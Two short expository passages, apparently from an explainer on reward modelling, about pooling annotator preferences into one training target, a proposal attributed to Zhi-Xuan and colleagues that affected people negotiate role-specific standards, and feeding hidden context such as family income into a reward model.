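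A pooled score also gives developers a single target for training. A chatbot has to answer new users even when nothing is known about them, and developers who scored each group separately would still have to decide how to combine the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to any use of combined preferences as the target. They propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate standards suited to its role, and they expect these standards to differ between systems. Developers could still use pooled comparisons to judge how well a reply meets an agreed standard, and people may disagree less about that than about what they like.

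Some hidden context can be made an input to the reward model. If the college chatbot asks about family income, and the training data include each annotator's answer, a single reward model can score information about the Pell Grant higher for students who need it than for others.
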